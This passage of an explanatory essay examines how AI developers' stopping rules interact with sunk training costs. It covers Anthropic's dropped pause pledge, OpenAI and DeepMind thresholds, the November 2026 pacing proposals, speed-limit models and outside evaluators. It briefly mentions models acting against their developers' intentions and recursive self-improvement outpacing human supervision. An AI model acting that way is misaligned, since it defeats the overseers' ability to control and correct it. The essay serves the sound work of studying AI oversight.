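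A developer could prevent this by applying the pre-training limit of 18 per cent at every gate, but it would then have to abandon some models that were, by its own figures, worth finishing. Under a milder rule, it could put off a decision once, but a second unclear result would be a reason to stop.

Experience with staged projects in other fields is mixed. Drug companies drop most of the drugs they test in people before the last and most expensive trials, so stages can lead to stopping, though a failed drug has usually also lost its commercial value. The small companies Guedj and Scharfstein studied went through the same phases as the large ones but had little reason to stop between them, and still pushed weak drugs forward.

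Frontier developers have one advantage in that they usually have several models to work on. But as far as is publicly known, none of the halts at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 ended a pretraining run partway through. Nobody yet knows from experience whether a bad test result would lead an AI company to abandon a run that was 30 per cent complete.

### The promise to pause, and its revision

The best-known commitment of this kind was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more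 powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

A model would trigger this rule when its abilities came close to a threshold, whether the company had spent a tenth of its budget or all of it. The rule also made the company responsible for having its protections ready, so a delay in building them would stop the training.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise. The company's reasons were mostly about its rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

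Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible, and quotes a board member who did not want the company to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without being able to steer towards them. He gave up his flexibility because he expected the song to impair his judgement. A developer that expects to accept more risk as it spends more money has the same reason to bind itself early.

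The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on openness. It includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company also promised to match its rivals' safety efforts, though Fortune judged that the policy left it significantly less constrained by its own rules than before. An outside reviewer of a risk report can embarrass the company, which may be enough to change a decision, but the report alone doesn't stop a training run.

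Many outsiders who follow the company closely believe the change broke Anthropic's commitments, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promise is worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run without having promised to. But the critics are right that a written gate is weak protection if the company can remove it when it gets close. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. The science changes quickly, so some revisions are bound to be improvements, but outsiders can't easily tell those from revisions made for convenience.

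The reasons Anthropic gave, competition and weak regulation, also had little to do with money already spent. They would have been reasons to drop the promise even if training were free. So the best-known case of a company loosening a stopping rule is evidence that such rules don't last, but much weaker evidence that sunk costs are to blame.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical", which take effect at different times. According to METR's December 2025 description, a model that reaches High in a dangerous ability needs security controls during development and robust safeguards before release. For biological weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice real help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory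 equipment.

The main decision about a High model can therefore come after the company has paid for all the training. Only the Critical level requires full safeguards during development, as it did for Astra, and it applies only once a model has the relevant ability or is close to it. OpenAI based the distinction on the severity of the danger, not cost, but as a result most of the dangerous models face their strictest test when the company has the least to save by stopping.

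Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and models that act against their developers' intentions. Its policy, like OpenAI's, sets conditions for halting deployment and development, and specifies how often the company will test. Both companies say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters at an early review because a careless test of a half-trained model would find almost nothing.

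### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals to make progress conditional on safety. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. A review would therefore have to come before the main spending.

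Amodei also wants a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, perhaps faster than people can supervise. He proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days "as an experiment", according to the essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

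OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

| Proposal | What it holds back | What lifts the restriction | Who decides |
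|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's legal wait | The same | 60 to 90 days, or longer | A government agency |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or using a model past the threshold | Matching safety and security | Government, under the proposed law |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Progress past each threshold | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Not stated |

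The waiting periods end on a set date whatever the tests find, so they are delays rather than gates. They could still make a gate possible. A full assessment of a model near a danger threshold takes up to a couple of weeks, so a 14-day wait leaves just enough time for one before the model starts work on its successor. A 60-day wait would leave time for outside testers and for the company to fix a problem. But the wait begins after the developer has already paid for training, and it doesn't stop staff from using the model for other things.

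*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, treats the gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait. Häggström thinks the company should stop altogether. He had compared Amodei's earlier plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, but after reading the new essay he decided that 85 was closer. He supposes that six more generations of models would lead to a dangerous level of ability, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

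In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use a model of AI progress built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other.

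According to the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, the delay gives the world very little extra time, but a gate before pretraining also sets the company back very little in the long race. The benefit comes from what the company does while it waits. Anthropic required "a higher standard of alignment and security" before it would train the next generation (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

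OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

OpenAI's suggested measure of progress, perplexity, may be more useful than it seems, because developers can forecast it before the final training run. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is usually e raised to the power of the loss, which developers can forecast accurately from small models. The loss of 1.94 in the earlier worked forecast corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.0, and a 1 per cent error in the loss gives a range from 6.8 to 7.1. If companies agreed not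 to go below a perplexity of, say, 7.5 without further safeguards, the developer would know that its model was going to fall below the limit before spending anything on the final run. It could also check perplexity easily at every gate during pretraining.

However, perplexity is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning and better tools add afterwards. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. A limit on perplexity could determine when a closer review is required, but the review would still need tests of dangerous abilities.

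### Limits on speed

A gate ties progress to evidence, but it doesn't set how quickly a developer may move to the next gate. Some harms take time to show, however many tests the developer runs. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this problem with a model in which people learn about a technology by using more of it and by waiting. In the model, using more is risky because no one can scale the technology back down, while waiting is safe but delays the benefits.

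A small example shows why a firm may go too fast. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If it is good, it brings society $10 billion a year at full scale and $4 billion at half scale. If it is bad, it costs society $50 billion a year at full scale and $10 billion at half scale. The technology lasts two years, and after the first year everyone knows whether it is good or bad.

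If the firm goes to full scale at once, society loses $4 billion on average over the two years. If the firm starts at half scale and expands only after good news, society gains $7.2 billion on average, even though it still bears the half-scale harm when the news is bad. But if the firm collects all the gains and bears only a fifth of the harm, it expects $12 billion from going to full scale at once and $10.4 billion from starting at half, so it expands too soon. A cap at half scale for the first year, lifted after good news, gives society the better result.

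Koh and Sanguanmoo call a cap of this kind an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the highest level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and the firm can choose any level up to the cap. They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however much it gains from taking risks, within the range the model allows. This is roughly because a firm that wants to go slower than the cap must have learned something worrying, and since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society would want to slow down too.

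Their second result bears more directly on sunk costs. A regulator may announce a strict rule, then abandon it once the technology has grown and the rule has become expensive. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator, treating earlier payments as sunk, never wants to replace it. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator has no reason to abandon this rule, because the cap in each period is the one it would choose afresh.

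Anthropic's promise to pause failed in this way. When the time came, the company preferred a different rule and wrote one. But a rule that a regulator would choose again at any time can't hold the regulator to a standard it no longer wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves out the cost of training. If the model included it, the cap would presumably loosen as developers spent money, for the same reason that society's threshold in the earlier example rises from 3.6 to 5.6 per cent. A speed limit is therefore credible partly because it doesn't try to hold anyone to the stricter early threshold.

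The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them. In June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a lot from more powerful models without significant harm.

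### Outsiders with access, and outsiders with a veto

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors. Anthropic committed to this in September and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. According to Amodei, an accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommends similar steps across the industry.

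Embedded evaluators could avoid some problems that ordinary outside testers face. They don't have to wait for a finished model, so they can be present at an early gate, when stopping still saves most of the money. They also have more than a few days to work, and they can see whether staff reran a test until the model passed. But they will get to know the people whose work they are judging, and will hear every day how close the model is to completion. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question, most students wanted to finish the plane even when it belonged to somebody else's company.

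Access also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything. Amodei would give that power to the government, which could block releases as well as training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

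A veto would change the decision a great deal if the person holding it counted everyone's losses. With $50 billion at stake, as in the earlier example, that person would stop the run if the risk exceeded 3.8 per cent at the first gate, 4.2 at the second, 4.8 at the third and 5.6 at the end. The developer would stop it only above 19, 21, 24 and 28 per cent. Giving the final decision to someone who counts all the harm therefore lowers the threshold from 28 to 5.6 per cent, while moving the developer's own review to the beginning of the run lowers it only to 19.

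Officials may not behave like that. The nuclear regulator changed a safety rule that was keeping the finished Shoreham plant from getting its licence, and a government that hopes to beat China to powerful AI has reasons to let a training run continue. Early gates would still help such a regulator, because it would be refusing a plan or a partly trained model instead of a finished one.

An official gate could make a developer less careful if passing it protected the company from lawsuits. If approval cut the developer's own loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, its threshold after training would double from 28 to 56 per cent, and safety would depend on the official reviewers. Amodei opposes such protection. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable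 care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough.

### If rivals keep going

The usual objection is that a company that stops at a gate merely hands the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports part of the argument with a model of competing laboratories. Each gains from being faster but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In this model, a voluntary promise to go slower achieves little unless it binds every laboratory.

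But a promise to go slower is different from a decision not to finish one dangerous model. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model with a 23 per cent chance of doing serious harm, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does harm is

1 − 0.77 × 0.77 = 41 per cent.

If one company stops, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Stopping alone would be useless only if it raised the other model's risk from 23 to 41 per cent. That could happen, for instance, if the careful company lost its influence over the industry's standards and its rival then cut back on safeguards. A company that argues stopping alone is useless should explain how its halt would have so large an effect. The case for going on is stronger if both models pose the same danger, because criminals who can't use one will use the other.

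Amodei's own theory of how companies influence each other counts against the claim that stopping alone is pointless. He describes a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers who favour a responsible practice push other companies to copy it. He admits that this works to some extent even for a company not in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that the safety standard at the top is still far too low. On either view, a company can give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

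Companies could also make their gates conditional on each other through a coordinated pause, in which each agrees to stop when a model reaches a certain threshold if the others do the same. This removes most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, and it suits thresholds that everyone can measure. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, modeled loosely on arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, it said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

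Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the negotiations failed. He expects safe superintelligence to take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead could cover. They disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. American companies can wait a few months to meet their own conditions for going on without losing their lead, but they will keep to those conditions through years of delay only if Chinese companies have them too.

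Verification would be hard in either case, but easier for gates placed by compute. An inspector or the chip supplier can tell whether a run has used 30 per cent of its planned compute and whether it then stopped, but it's much harder to tell from outside whether the developer had a good reason to start again.
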